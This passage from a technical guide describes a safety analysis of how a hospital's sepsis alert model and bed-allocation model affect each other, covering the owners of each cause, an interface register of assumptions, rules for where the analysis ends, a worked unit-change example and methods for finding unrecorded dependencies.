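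| Cause | Owner | How it leads to a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Readings fail to reach the store | Data manager | Both models use old values, so the alert is late and a sick patient may go to the general ward |
| The sepsis pipeline shows a blank when data are missing | Sepsis team | A bed manager assumes low risk and places the patient on the general ward, where nobody notices the decline |
| Doctors examine patients without alerts less often | Medical director | Staff discover sepsis late in a patient whom the model missed |
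| The bed-allocation model underestimates a group of patients | Bed-allocation team | These patients go to the general ward and deteriorate between rounds |
| The monitored unit is full | Head of bed management | Borderline patients go to the general ward, which can lead to either loss |
| Nurses have no time for extra readings | Ward nurse manager | The sepsis score stays out of date and the alert is late |
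| The store lists a patient under the wrong ward | Head of bed management | The pipeline doesn't ask for new readings, so the alert is late |

The person who owns a cause can't always remove it. The head of bed management, for example, can't add monitored beds, so has to agree on another remedy with the people affected, as in the rail procedure for transferring a hazard.

### The interface register

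The teams keep the assumptions that the review depends on in an interface register. Every row has one owner, who has agreed to it.

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Monitor | Event that reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood lactate results arrive within an hour, in milligrams per decilitre | Laboratory manager | Test results sent through to both models | Delivery time of each result, and a daily comparison of typical values | A new analyser, unit or test code |
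| Borderline patients on the general ward have vital signs no more than 45 minutes old | Ward nurse manager | A two-week trial at winter staffing | Age of the readings behind each borderline score | More than 5% of readings too old in any week, or a change in staffing |
| Each input variable means the same in live use as in training | Data manager | A silent trial and a comparison of every variable | Nightly recalculation for 100 patients | A change to the store, the calculation or either model |
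| Both teams train only on records from before either model came into use | Data manager | A dated, read-only copy | A check of the copy before every training run | The end of the 12 months, or a new definition of sepsis |
| Nobody uses the billing report for care, staffing or training | Head of finance | A signed list of readers and their purposes | Monthly review of who opened the report | A new reader or purpose |

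The 45-minute interval is based on what the ward can manage. On a winter day with 20 borderline patients and 12 monitored beds, eight of the patients are on the general ward. If one set of readings takes four minutes, measuring all eight every half-hour would take 64 minutes per hour, more than one nurse can do. Measuring them every 45 minutes takes about 43 minutes per hour. The sepsis team also has to make its pipeline recalculate whenever new readings arrive, not just on the hour, or the alert could still miss its one-hour limit.

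Experience with real systems supports the row on input variables. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a framework for running models inside a medical record system, reports silent trials (shadow mode) of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. AUROC was generally several percentage points lower in these trials than on past data. Possible reasons include changes over time, inputs that were unavailable in live use, and imperfect matches between training and live data.

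The developers of Scotland's SPARRA model faced such a mismatch. They built version 4 in a secure environment and couldn't take the trained model out because it might have leaked patient information. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, they rebuilt the data processing outside and retrained the model only after every input variable matched. The data manager could ask for evidence of the same match before each release.

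People can also use the register to see where to report problems. In their case studies, Rismani and colleagues repeatedly found no feedback between teams, such as between a dataset's creators and the developers who later trained a model on it. A sepsis developer who finds strange values in the frozen records would know from the register to call the data manager.

### Where to stop

The graph ends somewhere, and the teams need a reason for each end. They adopt two rules:

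- **Upstream:** stop at a source only if nothing in the group influences it, its owner has accepted an assumption in the register, and a monitor would reveal a broken assumption in time to prevent a loss.
- **Downstream:** follow each output until it leads to a loss, returns to the group, or reaches someone whose own output does neither.

Under the downstream rule, the teams stop searching at the billing report, as long as the last row of the register remains true. Under the upstream rule, they stop at the settings of the laboratory's analysers, because more alerts can lengthen the queue for blood tests but don't change the unit in which an analyser reports a result.

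The teams test the upstream rule with a changed unit. High blood lactate is a common warning sign of sepsis. At 06:00 on a Monday, the laboratory switches from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, which makes every number about nine times smaller. At 08:00, a very sick patient's result, which would have been 36, arrives as 4. Both models process this as a low value. No alert goes out, and the bed-allocation model recommends the general ward. A check for impossible values wouldn't catch the error, because 4 milligrams per decilitre is possible.

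The daily comparison of typical values would reveal the change at midnight, 16 hours too late for this patient. The laboratory manager has accepted the assumption and the group doesn't influence it, but the monitor is too slow, so the teams can't end the review here yet. They can extend it to how the laboratory approves changes, or make the monitor faster.

The teams choose a better monitor. The laboratory adds the unit to every result, and feature calculation rejects any result in the wrong unit and shows clinicians that the value is missing. The data manager also tracks the median of the last 30 results, in case someone changes the unit but not its label. If the laboratory sends 20 results an hour, the median falls sharply after about 48 minutes, when 16 of the 30 are in the new unit. Staff then have to recheck the patients who had results in that time. With these changes, the teams can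 end their safety analysis at the analysers.

The example for the downstream rule adds a consumer that nobody has declared. The staffing office finds the hourly file of sepsis scores in a shared folder and starts using it to assign nurses for the night. Wards with low scores get fewer nurses, so their nurses take vital signs less often. The model then has less evidence that patients are getting worse, and the scores on those wards stay low.

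The downstream rule would work if the teams knew about the staffing office, but nobody can apply it to a consumer that isn't on the graph. The office's decisions affect ward monitoring, so the output returns to the group, and under the rule the office would become the group's ninth member. The teams would then reopen the row on 45-minute readings, since the two-week trial assumed a different number of nurses. They could also cut the new loop by setting a minimum number of nurses for each ward, whatever the ward's scores.

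### Searching for links that nobody drew

The teams can never prove that the graph is complete. The most dangerous link may be one that neither team knows about, and a graph without it gives both teams false confidence. But they can look for missing arrows, and some kinds are fairly easy to find.

Data-lineage records list which program wrote each table or file and which programs read it. The data manager can compare these records with the graph and ask about every reader missing from the graph. Lineage works well inside the systems that record it, but it usually ends when someone exports a file. The records might therefore list the program that writes the hourly scores without showing that the staffing office uses them.

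Access logs can fill part of this gap. Suppose 14 accounts opened the file in the last 90 days and the graph explains 11 of them. The other three belong to a backup program, a researcher, and the staffing office. The log shows who opened the file but not what they did with it, so the data manager has to call the researcher and the staffing office. Shared accounts are harder to trace. If six departments use an account named "reports", a log entry under that name could come from any of them.

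Neither source covers influence that passes through patients and staff. To find it, the hospital can deliberately make a small change and see what else changes. For example, the sepsis team might slightly lower its alert threshold on randomly chosen days, with the ethics committee's approval. Lowering the threshold is safer than raising it because it produces more alerts. The teams then compare these days with ordinary days. If laboratory results are slower on the low-threshold days, or the bed-allocation model recommends more monitored beds, the teams draw an arrow from the alerts to whichever was affected.

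Such a trial needs a lot of data. Suppose results normally take an average of 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute delay at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 3,500 results from each kind of day. For a four-minute delay, about 900 are enough. In practice the hospital would need more, because results from the same day wait in the same queue and so are not independent.

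Even if the hospital used all of these methods, it would miss several kinds of link. A coordinator who phones a ward to ask for its scores leaves no entry in any log. Two influences can cancel out during the trial but stop doing so later, for instance when the laboratory hires more staff. A trial held while the monitored unit has spare beds won't reveal a link that appears only when the unit is full, and a trial of a few weeks can't show an effect that takes a year to build up. Some links run outside the hospital. If local clinics learn that the hospital catches sepsis early, they may send patients in later, with different symptoms from those in the training data, and the hospital's records would show only that its patients had changed.
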